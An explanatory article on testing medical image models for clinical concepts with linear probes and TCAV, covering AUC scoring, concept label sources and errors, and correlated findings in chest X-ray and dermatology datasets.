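# Testing medical image models for clinical concepts when the concepts are correlated

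## What does it mean to probe an image model for a clinical concept?

A medical image classifier takes a scan or photograph and returns a score for each diagnosis it was trained to recognise. Clinicians describe the same images in words, noting findings such as a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or an irregular pigment network in a mole. Findings like these are clinical concepts, which people have defined and can label in an image. Probing a model for a clinical concept means testing whether the numbers the model computes from an image contain information about the finding, using human labels as the reference.

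Heat maps are the more familiar way to examine an image model. They mark the pixels that most affect its output. As Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability*, this shows where the model is sensitive but not what it is sensitive to. A bright patch at the base of a lung could reflect fluid, a tube or the edge of the diaphragm. Concept-based methods give a named finding instead of a patch, and Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) treat them as a separate category of explanation method in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*.

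### From pixels to a representation

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the pixel values, applies a simple nonlinear step (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes on the resulting list of numbers. The next layer does the same to that list. The final layer usually computes one weighted sum per diagnosis, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher predicted probability. Training adjusts the weights, using many labelled images, to bring the outputs closer to the labels.

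A model's representation of an image at a given layer is the list of numbers it computes for the image at that layer. If the layer has 512 outputs, each image is represented as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Splitting the network at layer $l$ gives two parts. The first, $g_l$, turns an image $x$ into a representation $a = g_l(x)$, and the second, $h_{l,k}$, turns that representation into the logit for diagnosis $k$.

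Freezing a model means no longer changing its weights. In much of current medical imaging, a hospital or company takes a large network that someone else has trained, known as a foundation encoder, freezes it for practical reasons, and adds a small classifier for each new finding. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes the simplest method, in which the developer keeps the whole network frozen and trains a single linear layer on top. Freezing also helps someone who wants to examine the network, because if the weights changed while the probe was learning, a good score might reflect what the network had just learned from the concept labels.

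### Training the probe and scoring it

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network, without altering the network, and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at different points. They probed for the classes that the network already predicted, but noted that any other set of labels could be used.

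For a clinical concept the procedure runs as follows. A researcher collects an example set, images with the finding and images without it, runs them all through the frozen model and stores the representations. The researcher then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for images with the finding and close to 0 for the rest. This is ordinary logistic regression with activations as the inputs. The score that counts comes from images the probe has not seen, preferably from other patients, since a probe with hundreds of adjustable weights can memorise a small example set.

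The probe is kept linear because a more powerful classifier could work out the finding from any layer that still held most of the pixel information, so its success would reveal little about the model. Alain and Bengio use information theory to explain that no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, yet later layers often make the answer easier to read. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, their probes' error on a large set of everyday photographs fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a distinction is, but it does not by itself show that training made it accessible. On handwritten digits, the untrained random layers of a small network already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A careful study therefore compares the results with those of the same probe on an untrained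 copy of the network.

Accuracy, the share of images that the probe labels correctly, is the plainest score and a poor one for rare findings. If 5 radiographs in 100 show an effusion, a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 95% of the time. Medical papers therefore mostly report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding receives a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting half:

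$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

Suppose three positive images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative images score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive image scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how common the finding is or on the choice of cut-off.

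Low probe scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) describes probes that were trained on features from five depths of a frozen CT encoder to tell whether the kidney on one side was abnormal. The AUC rose from 0.482 at the shallowest stage to 0.605 at the fourth, then fell to 0.570 at the last. With an untrained version of the same architecture, it never exceeded 0.544. Training the whole network on the task raised the AUC to 0.840. The scans therefore contained the signal, but the frozen features either lacked most of it or held it in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

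Probe results also depend on which activations the researcher reads. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which divide the image into small patches and compute one list of numbers per patch, plus a summary list for the whole image. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, inserted tiny disturbances into clean radiographs and trained probes to tell the altered images from the originals. Probes on the summary list performed at chance, with AUCs of 0.500 to 0.524, while probes on the patches that overlapped the disturbance reached AUCs close to 1.0, using the same frozen models and the same pass through the network. A null result for a small nodule may therefore reflect the choice of summary more than the model, although probing the patches works only if someone supplies the location.

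### The probe as a direction

The points where $w \cdot a + b = 0$ form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, in the space of representations. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the side where the images with the finding lie. Scaling $w$ to length 1 gives the concept direction $v$, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced as a concept activation vector, or CAV. Moving a representation along $v$ is supposed to represent more of the finding with everything else unchanged, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

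Logistic regression is one way to get such a vector. Another is to subtract the average representation of the negative images from that of the positive ones. With either method, the direction depends on the negative images as well as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues built directions for dermatological concepts in a melanoma classifier. Their probes were weak, with accuracies of 50–65% when the negatives were random skin images and 60–75% when they were images that experts had labelled "absent" for the concept. The choice of negatives also changed how the concept directions related to one another.

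To compare directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues used it to rank images against a direction. When they ranked a collection of striped images against a direction learned from pictures of chief executives, pinstripes came out on top. They also noted that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to give directions far from right angles, which they considered natural.

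Nicolson and colleagues showed how strong the effect can be, using synthetic images of coloured shapes. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity when every colour appeared equally often on every shape. When red and triangle only ever occurred together, their similarity approached that between directions for "red" learned from different random sets of negative examples.

### From direction to output: the TCAV score

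Nothing so far involves the diagnosis. A probe reads the representation at layer $l$ and ignores everything the model does afterwards. Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to connect the two. For an image $x$, take a very small step along the concept direction and see whether the logit for diagnosis $k$ goes up or down:

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(a + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(a) \cdot v, \qquad a = g_l(x)$$

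The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}(a)$ lists how strongly the logit responds to each activation, and the dot product picks out the response along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which the response is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}\right|}{\left|X_k\right|}$$

With two activations and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, an image whose gradient is $(2, -1)$ gives $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$ and counts towards the score. An image whose gradient is $(1, -2)$ gives $S = 0.6 - 1.6 = -1.0$ and does not. If the class contained only these two images, its score would be 0.5, even though the negative response is more than twice as large as the positive one, because the score depends only on the sign of each response. A score near 1 means a small step along the direction nearly always raises the output, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and a score of 0.5 means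 it has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a direction, and that direction yields a TCAV score. To guard against chance results, Kim and colleagues relearn the direction many times (typically 500), each time against a new batch of random images, and apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. They accept the concept only if the test rejects a mean of 0.5 after correction for multiple testing. Nicolson and colleagues compare against chance more directly. They learn one set of directions from concept images and another by separating random images from other random images, then test whether the two sets have the same mean score, at a threshold of p < 0.01. The mean score for random directions is often close to 0.5, but not always.

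Repetition is also needed because the TCAV score can vary between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, observe that the same model and concept may give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, for logistic regression and under mild assumptions, that the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random images grows. The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way. When the model's response for an image is close to zero, a minute change in the direction can flip its sign, which switches that image's contribution to the count between 0 and 1. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace this yes-or-no count with a graded one, so that a response near zero counts as about one half.

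All these precautions address random error. A direction that is wrong in the same way every time still passes the significance test easily. If most of the example images of a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, all 500 directions will partly represent the drain, and the scores will be very similar.

### The first medical use

Kim and colleagues tried their method on a model that uses photographs of the back of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative, the most severe). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. To learn a direction for one of these diagnostic concepts, the researchers took the negative examples from the other concepts, so that the direction would separate the concepts from each other.

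For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that belong to that grade and low for one that does not. For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did HMA, a category of aneurysms more common in grade 2. The model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

Later work in medicine followed this pattern, which is appealing because a clinician could read the output and suggest a correction. But the evidence is limited to an error pattern that fits the scores and one expert's agreement. The same paper includes a controlled test on photographs of cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, where the researchers could check what the network relied on by removing the captions. They had no equivalent check for retinas. Eyes with one sign of the disease tend to have others,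 so part of the score for the direction labeled HMA might come from whatever else those eyes had in common.

### What people conclude from a successful probe

Schnoor and colleagues give the usual interpretation of the two measurements, in which the probe's accuracy shows whether the network encodes the concept and the TCAV score shows whether the network uses it. This interpretation also assumes that the direction represents the named concept and nothing else, so good results on both measurements are taken to support three claims at once. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false.

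A probe that beats chance on new images shows that the concept is readable. Calling the concept encoded is a stronger claim, that the representation carries information about it beyond what correlated findings supply. Testing this claim requires images in which the correlated finding is held constant. Kale and Bajwa (2026) give an example in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, an audit of five models that answer written questions about chest radiographs. A linear probe on one of them, Lingshu, detected pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) with an AUC of 0.786. Many of the positive images came from patients who had already been treated and still had a drain in the chest. On the 92 positives without a drain, the AUC was 0.598. The representation seems to carry some information about the collapsed lung itself, but far less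 than the AUC of 0.786 suggests.

Even when a representation encodes two findings well, the direction fitted for each can mix them, because it depends on the examples used to fit it. Two concepts are entangled when a direction labelled with one also responds to the other. Cosine similarity between the two directions can only warn of entanglement, because either fitted direction may be inaccurate. A better test compares images that differ in the other concept but not in the labelled one. The probe's score should not change between them.

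Showing that a model uses a concept requires changing that concept in the representation or the image and observing whether the diagnosis changes. TCAV does this for an infinitely small step along a given concept direction, so if that direction mixes in other concepts, the score reflects them too. In one version of the coloured-shapes experiment, where triangles were the only red shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found high TCAV scores for "red" in the class "striped triangles". But the network had correctly classified every striped triangle in the test set, whatever its colour, so they concluded that it was unlikely to be using red.

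Conversely, a probe can read a finding that does not affect the model's answer. Two of the models that Kale and Bajwa audited, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" to the pneumothorax question for all 864 test images, 432 of which were positive. A linear probe nevertheless recovered pneumothorax from the hidden representations of both models. Because their answers never varied, they could not have depended on the finding, though the probabilities behind them may still have shifted a little between images.

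## Where do the concept labels come from, and why are they correlated?

Researchers train a probe on concept labels and usually score it against more labels from the same source, so labelling mistakes can affect both the training and the score. In medical imaging, the labels come from clinicians who look at the images, from software that extracts them from written reports, from measurements, and from other AI models.

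### Labels from clinicians

Dermatologists describe skin lesions in a fixed vocabulary, which makes their field convenient for concept labelling. Simon Fraser University's *7-point criteria evaluation Database* (derm7pt) has an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image (a magnified view without surface reflections) for each of 1,011 patients. Its labels follow the seven-point checklist, a scoring rule for melanoma. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe the rule in *AI-Enhanced 7-Point Checklist for Melanoma Detection Using Clinical Knowledge Graphs*. An atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and irregular blood vessels count two points each. Irregular pigmentation, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and regression structures count one point each. A total of three or more prompts further evaluation, often a biopsy.

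Some of these criteria are either absent or present. Others have grades. A pigment network can be absent, typical or atypical, and streaks can be absent, regular or irregular. Fu, Bi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Graph-Based Intercategory and Intermodality Network for Multilabel Classification and Melanoma Diagnosis* that assigning these values by eye is subjective and that observers disagree.

Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, measured how much experts differ in labeling these features. Twenty experts marked 31 dermoscopic features on 248 images, with five readers per image. The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement was good to excellent for 14 of the 31 features. It was 0.76 for blue-whitish veil and 0.83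 for typical pigment network, but only 0.58 for atypical network and 0.28 for irregular dots. When the researchers merged all the kinds of network into one category, the readers agreed completely. Their disagreement was about the kind of network, and often some readers marked a patch of skin as typical while others marked the same patch as atypical. Other experts had submitted these images as clear examples of the features, so agreement on routine images is probably lower.

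Measured agreement also depends on the choice of score. For "peppering", a scatter of fine grey dots, the readers agreed 92% of the time and Gwet's AC was 0.91, yet Fleiss' kappa, an older chance-corrected score, was −0.04. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often readers say yes. If they say yes 96% of the time, two readers answering at random at that rate would also agree about 92% of the time, so kappa would be close to zero.

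*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of skin disease. It includes 3,230 photographs from an online collection called Fitzpatrick 17k and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). One dermatologist marked which of 48 concepts each image showed. A second dermatologist reviewed 323 of the images and accepted 1,056 of the 1,082 concepts marked on them (97.6%). This reviewer only ticked the existing marks that seemed right, so the check could not reveal concepts that the first dermatologist had missed. Two more dermatologists labelled 956 images independently and agreed with the SkinCon labels 94% of the time.

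That 94% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds. The reviewed images each had about 3.4 of the 48 concepts marked. If the figure counts shared absences as agreement, two people who each marked 3.4 concepts at random would agree on about 87% of the labels.

### Labels from radiology reports

Chest X-ray collections are too large for radiologists to label by hand, so their makers extract labels from the reports that radiologists wrote during normal care. CheXpert (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A rule-based program searches each report's summary for mentions of 14 observations and uses the surrounding words to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain (for example, "cannot exclude pneumothorax"). The program leaves an observation blank if the summary doesn't mention it.

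Irvin and colleagues checked the program against two radiologists' reading of 1,000 reports. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 when both are perfect. Averaged over the observations, F1 was 0.948 for finding mentions, 0.899 for recognising negations and 0.770 for recognising uncertainty. These figures show how well the program reads reports. They do not show whether the report describes the image correctly, or whether the radiologist left something out. For that reason Irvin and colleagues also had panels of radiologists label 200 validation studies and 500 test studies directly from the images. (A study is one examination, which may include several radiographs.)

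The same program can do worse on reports from another hospital. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a Boston hospital's reports on 377,110 images of emergency department patients. One radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand as a check. The program still found mentions of pleural effusion well, with an F1 of 0.973. For uncertain mentions of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), its F1 was 0.207, compared with 0.796 at Stanford, though only ten of the 687 reports contained one. Johnson and colleagues also ran a second program, NegBio, and flagged the cases where the two disagreed. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and for pneumothorax, these were under 1% of studies. But both programs used the same list of phrases, so they would miss the same unusual wordings.

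The F1 scores do not fully reflect the problem with blank labels. Radiologists often write "no pneumothorax" but rarely write "no atelectasis". In MIMIC-CXR, 18.6% of studies have an explicit negative label for pneumothorax. For atelectasis, only 0.4% have a negative label, while 19.8% have a positive one. A researcher who needs negative examples of atelectasis therefore has to use reports that do not mention it. Some of those patients will have atelectasis that the radiologist considered too minor to include in the summary.

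### Labels from measurements and from other models

Some labels depend partly on a measurement and a cut-off instead of entirely on the reader's judgement. Radiologists commonly call the heart enlarged if it is wider than half the chest on a standard frontal radiograph. Hearts with heart-to-chest width ratios of 0.49 and 0.51 look alike but get opposite labels, and a small measuring error can change either label. Training a probe to predict the ratio itself avoids the cut-off. Some visual concepts also depend on size. SkinCon distinguishes a macule, a flat lesion under 1 cm across, from a patch, which is larger. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from a photograph is subjective.

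A vision-language model, a network trained on images paired with text, can label concepts without a human annotator. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) gave such a model an image and a list of concept names, computed the similarity between the image and each name, and marked a concept as present if its similarity exceeded a threshold. A language model then made a diagnosis from the list of concepts. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the dataset's own annotations, the diagnoses improved on all three skin datasets. The predicted labels therefore contained errors that affected the diagnoses, although this test does not measure the error rate for each concept. Such labels may also add correlation. If training captions usually mention two findings together, the model may give both a high similarity when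 the image shows only one.

### What label errors do to a probe's score

Suppose the labelling errors are unrelated to anything in the image except whether the finding is truly there. Let $q_1$ be the share of images labelled positive that really show the finding, and $q_0$ the share of images labelled negative that also show it. Now pick one image with each label. With probability $q_1(1-q_0)$ the labels are right about both images, and with probability $(1-q_1)q_0$ they are wrong about both, so that the pair is reversed. Otherwise the two images have the same true status, and the probe ranks them by a coin toss. Adding up these cases gives

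$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (q_1 - q_0)\left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 90% of the images labelled positive and 5% of those labelled negative actually show the finding, a perfect probe has a measured AUC of 0.925, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.80 has a measured AUC of 0.755. Under this assumption, noise in the test labels makes a representation look less informative than it is.

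The assumption often fails because labellers make systematic mistakes. Irvin and colleagues point out that radiologists very often write "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation" (consolidation is the filling of the lung's air spaces with fluid or other material). The program marks both findings as uncertain, but when the expert panel looked at the images, it often judged such cases to be atelectasis and not consolidation. A researcher who counts every uncertain label as positive therefore labels many cases of atelectasis as positive for consolidation. A probe trained and tested on those labels can score well by detecting atelectasis, and its score could even exceed the ceiling that the formula gives for a probe that detects consolidation itself.

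Labelling errors are also concentrated in the images most useful for separating two correlated findings, which are the discordant cases, where one finding is present and the other is absent. Suppose two findings truly differ in 10% of images, and one of the two labels is wrong in a random 5%. The labels will then differ in 14% of images, and about a third of these differences will be labelling errors. An expert should therefore recheck any discordant cases used in a test.

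### Why findings occur together

For two findings $A$ and $B$ with yes-or-no labels, the correlation is

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of images with each finding and $p_{AB}$ is the share with both. It equals 0 if the findings are independent and 1 if they always appear together.

The published counts for CheXpert show that findings on chest X-rays cluster. If its twelve disease findings were independent, 5.3% of studies would have none of them (the product of the shares without each finding). Irvin and colleagues report that 8.9% of training studies have the label "No Finding", which the program assigns when none of the twelve is positive or uncertain. For MIMIC-CXR, the same calculation predicts about 19%, but the actual share is 33%. In both collections, more studies than expected have no findings, so the findings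 must be concentrated in the rest. In derm7pt, Wang and colleagues found irregular pigmentation in 42% of the cases with an atypical pigment network, and an atypical network in 31% of the cases with irregular pigmentation. The two percentages differ because irregular pigmentation is about a third more common than an atypical network. They imply a positive correlation only if irregular pigmentation occurs in fewer than 42% of all cases.

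Concept labels are correlated partly because a single disease can produce several findings. When the left side of the heart fails, pressure rises in the blood vessels of the lungs, and fluid leaks into the lung tissue (pulmonary oedema) and the space around the lungs (pleural effusion). Each can occur without the other, since pneumonia or cancer can also cause an effusion, but a hospital that treats many patients with heart failure will often see them together. Tumour grade and stage are linked in a similar way. Readers may strengthen the association by using one finding to interpret another. Irvin and colleagues show an example in which an enlarged heart helped determine the label for hazy lungs. The radiologist judged the two findings to be "most consistent with cardiogenic pulmonary edema".

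Definitions can also force labels to overlap. Consolidation is one kind of lung opacity, a general term for any area that looks abnormally white, so every image labeled with consolidation should also be labeled with opacity, though an image with opacity may not show consolidation. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) treats the CheXpert labels as a hierarchy of this sort. CheXpert has 12,730 training studies positive for consolidation and 92,669 positive for lung opacity, so at most 14% of the opacity cases can have a positive consolidation label. Labels taken from reports can break the hierarchy, because a radiologist who writes "consolidation" may not mention opacity.

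Grades of the same feature exclude each other. A lesion in derm7pt cannot be labelled as having both regular and irregular streaks, so the two labels are negatively correlated. If 10% of lesions have regular streaks and 25% have irregular ones, $\varphi$ is −0.19. The concept directions may nevertheless be similar. When Nicolson and colleagues used lesions without visible vascular structures as the negative examples, the direction for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the direction for irregular ones and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. They suggest that the two directions were similar because they shared negatives. Both would then partly represent the presence of any vessels. The pattern disappeared when they used random images as negatives.

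Treatment also leaves traces in the image, such as the chest drains in Kale and Bajwa's pneumothorax images. Daneshjou and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers more often missed a pneumothorax when there was no drain. Tubes, pacemakers and other support devices appear in 56% of the CheXpert training studies, so a model could use them as a cue for many serious conditions.

Finally, correlation depends on which patients enter the dataset. According to dermoscopedia's *Seven Point Checklist*, researchers tested the seven criteria on a selected group of 117 melanomas and 225 atypical moles and chose them for their frequent association with melanoma. Any collection that mixes melanomas with harmless moles will therefore tend to show correlations among such criteria. Selection can also create negative correlations. Suppose two warning signs are independent in the population, each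 occurs in 20% of moles, and doctors biopsy a mole if it has at least one of them. Among the biopsied moles, 56% have the second sign, but only 20% of those with the first sign do, so the two signs are strongly negatively correlated in this group. This matters for collections such as DDI, in which every lesion had a biopsy.

### Correlation in patients, in training data and in auditing data

Because of heart failure, oedema and effusion are correlated in patients everywhere, and a good model should use that correlation. Suppose 40% of the patients on a ward have an effusion, but 70% of those with pulmonary oedema do. If a radiograph shows oedema clearly but cuts off the lower edge of the lungs, where a small effusion would collect, the best estimate of that patient's chance of having an effusion is 70%, not 40%. Fu and colleagues connected the checklist criteria to one another inside their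 network because they expected the correlations to improve its predictions, and *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) recommends doing the same for the CheXpert labels. Related directions for oedema and effusion are therefore not in themselves a sign of a fault. The model fails only if it cannot tell the two findings apart when a patient has just one of them.

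Training data can contain further correlations that do not hold for future patients. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) created one by removing from MIMIC-CXR every patient who had atelectasis but no support device. The study trained a classifier on the remaining patients, turned sentences from radiology reports into concept directions, and ranked the sentences by how strongly each direction raised the output for atelectasis. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 referred to support devices, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the unaltered data. A model that has learned to rely on support devices to detect atelectasis will do worst on patients who have not yet been treated for it.

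The auditing dataset, on which researchers fit and test their probes, has correlations that may be absent from the model's training data. Nicolson and colleagues, for instance, took their dermatological concepts from derm7pt but examined a classifier trained on ISIC 2019. Concept frequencies differ widely between collections. In SkinCon, brown colouring appears in 55% of the DDI images and 21% of the Fitzpatrick 17k images, while reddened skin appears in 36% and 58% respectively. Test sets can also differ from the training data by design. Johnson and colleagues chose theirs to include enough of every disease, so 89% of its studies have a finding, compared with 77% in the training set.

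Changing the mix of patients can by itself change the correlation between signs. If two signs each appear in 60% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles, and are independent within each group, their correlation is 0.11 in a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas. It is 0.28 in a collection with 30% melanomas, the share in derm7pt after Patrício and colleagues reduced it to melanomas and moles. Among melanomas alone, it is zero. Probes fitted to each of these groups could learn different directions for the same sign from the same frozen model.

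## Which clinical concepts have been found in medical image models?

Researchers have reported clinical concepts in many medical image models, including the texture of cell nuclei on microscope slides and fluid around the lungs on radiographs. Most of these results show that a concept can be read from the model. Few of the studies hold correlated findings constant, so it is usually unclear whether the model encodes the labeled concept or another that tends to occur with it.

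### Measurements of cell nuclei

Some clinical concepts come in degrees. In the Nottingham system for grading breast cancer, for example, larger nuclei earn a higher grade. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no probe with a linear regression. For each image patch $j$ they took a measurement $c_j$, such as the average area of the nuclei, and chose the vector $v$ for which $v \cdot a_j$ came closest to $c_j$ overall. This regression concept vector points towards representations of larger nuclei. The usual score for such a fit is the coefficient of determination,

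$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (c_j - \hat{c}_j)^2}{\sum_j (c_j - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\hat{c}_j$ is the predicted value and $\bar{c}$ is the average measurement. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a regression that does no better than predicting the average every time.

Graziani and colleagues trained a ResNet-101, an image network, to tell tumour from normal tissue in lymph nodes, with an accuracy of 92%. They took their measurements from 300 patches of breast tissue in a separate collection, where annotators had already outlined the nuclei. The early layers already predicted nuclear area and three measures of texture, but not eccentricity (how elongated the nuclei are) or the Euler coefficient (which reflects holes in a shape). For the Euler coefficient, $R^2$ averaged about zero and varied widely between runs, so its direction was probably random.

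They then computed TCAV scores, which were 0.75 for the direction for contrast (how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness) and 0.1 for the direction for correlation (a texture measure of how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other). More contrast therefore tended to push the output towards "tumour", and more correlation tended to push it away. But the significance test on the TCAV scores also gave p = 0.01 for the Euler direction, right at the chosen threshold, although the regression had shown no relationship for it. Testing Graziani and colleagues' alternative score, which multiplies the average sensitivity (relative to its spread) by $R^2$, gave p = 1.0 for the same direction.

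Contrast and correlation look like two pieces of evidence, but their definitions tie them together. Both come from the same table of how often each pair of brightness levels occurs side by side. If the table counts every pair in both directions and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the brightness levels in it, then

$$\text{contrast} = 2\sigma^2\,(1 - \text{correlation})$$

If the variance stays the same, contrast can rise only if correlation falls, so the two TCAV scores may largely reflect one property of the nuclei. Graziani and colleagues fitted each direction separately, without holding the other measurements constant.

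### Visual attributes on chest CT

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *GreenRFM*. They used a language model to turn chest CT reports into labels for 18 diagnoses, trained a network on those labels, and then trained it further to match scans with their reports. They compared it with a network of the same design trained only to match scans with reports, an approach called CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training). They fitted linear probes on 47,149 scans and tested them on 3,039 others.

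For the 18 diagnoses, the mean AUC was 0.861 for GreenRFM and 0.815 for the comparison network. GreenRFM had trained on these labels, so this mainly confirms that the training worked. The visual attributes are a more informative test, because GreenRFM had no separate labels for them during training. A language model marked each attribute present if the report clearly described it and absent otherwise.

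| Attribute | Positive test scans | AUC, GreenRFM | AUC, comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 413 | 0.905 | 0.880 |
| Diffuse | 1,113 | 0.866 | 0.819 |
| On one side only | 67 | 0.811 | 0.685 |
| Net-like (reticular) | 220 | 0.774 | 0.704 |
| Symmetric on both sides | 1,588 | 0.751 | 0.708 |
| Nodular | 1,509 | 0.727 | 0.651 |
| Linear | 493 | 0.711 | 0.622 |
| Focal | 1,160 | 0.700 | 0.605 |
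| Low density | 309 | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| High density | 199 | 0.653 | 0.632 |

The mean was 0.757 for GreenRFM and 0.696 for the comparison network. Patchy and diffuse shadows were easy to read from both networks, but density was hard.

The probe for "patchy" shadows may score high because it detects consolidation. Radiologists often describe consolidation and other lung opacities as "patchy", and both are among the 18 diagnoses. The AUC cannot distinguish a probe that detects patchiness from one that detects consolidation.

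Another analysis by Li and colleagues partly controls for this. Among scans that shared a diagnosis, they checked whether each scan's nearest neighbours in GreenRFM's representation had the same kind of shape (nodular, patchy, linear or reticular). Averaged over the 18 diagnoses, 78.1% of the five nearest neighbours matched, compared with 71.7% of the 50 nearest. The representation therefore seems to carry some information about shape beyond the shared diagnosis, although the scans could still differ in the other 17 diagnoses.

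They also used centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between representations match the similarities between labels. For the visual attributes, it was 0.162 in GreenRFM, 0.168 in the comparison network and 0.027 for random features. So the probes improved, but the overall association with the attributes did not. Training on diagnoses may have made the attributes easier for a linear probe to read, or it may have made the diagnoses clearer in the representations, so that the attribute probes could rely on them.

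GreenRFM may have a similar problem. Its heat maps for an enlarged spleen often highlighted the liver as well. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may compare the sizes of the two organs or rely on how often they are enlarged together.

### Concepts named through text

Text can replace labelled example images. A vision-language model maps images and sentences into one shared space. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson and colleagues learned a linear map from that space to the representation of the classifier being tested, mainly by running the same images through both models. The map then turns a sentence's position in the shared space into a concept direction $v$. They worked at the last layer before the logits, where the gradient of the logit for diagnosis $k$ is its weight vector $w_k$. The sensitivity is therefore $w_k \cdot v$ for every image, so the test requires no images.

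One study ranked 5,000 sentences from MIMIC-CXR reports for each output of a ResNet-50 and judged whether the top 50 were relevant. All 50 were relevant for pleural effusion, 47 for an enlarged heart, 45 for oedema and 28 for atelectasis. Atelectasis was also the finding the classifier detected least well (AUC 0.73).

A sentence could count as relevant even if it mentioned several findings. One of the top five sentences for atelectasis also described a drain and a small effusion, and another described large effusions next to the atelectasis. Directions made from such sentences therefore mix findings. Nicolson and colleagues also counted "bilateral parenchymal opacities" as relevant to oedema, although pneumonia can also cause them.

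In the study's experiment with support devices, the AUC alone could have failed to reveal the association planted in the training data. The classifier trained on these data detected atelectasis with an AUC of 0.81 on a test set with the same bias, but 0.68 on the ordinary test set. The study included no comparable test for telling two findings apart.

In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) labelled single neurons, the individual entries in a representation, with text terms. They ran mammograms through a network and recorded how strongly each image activated each neuron. They then used Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model, to compute how well each image matched each of 763 terms, about half of them unrelated to mammography. They gave each neuron the term that best matched the images that activated it most.

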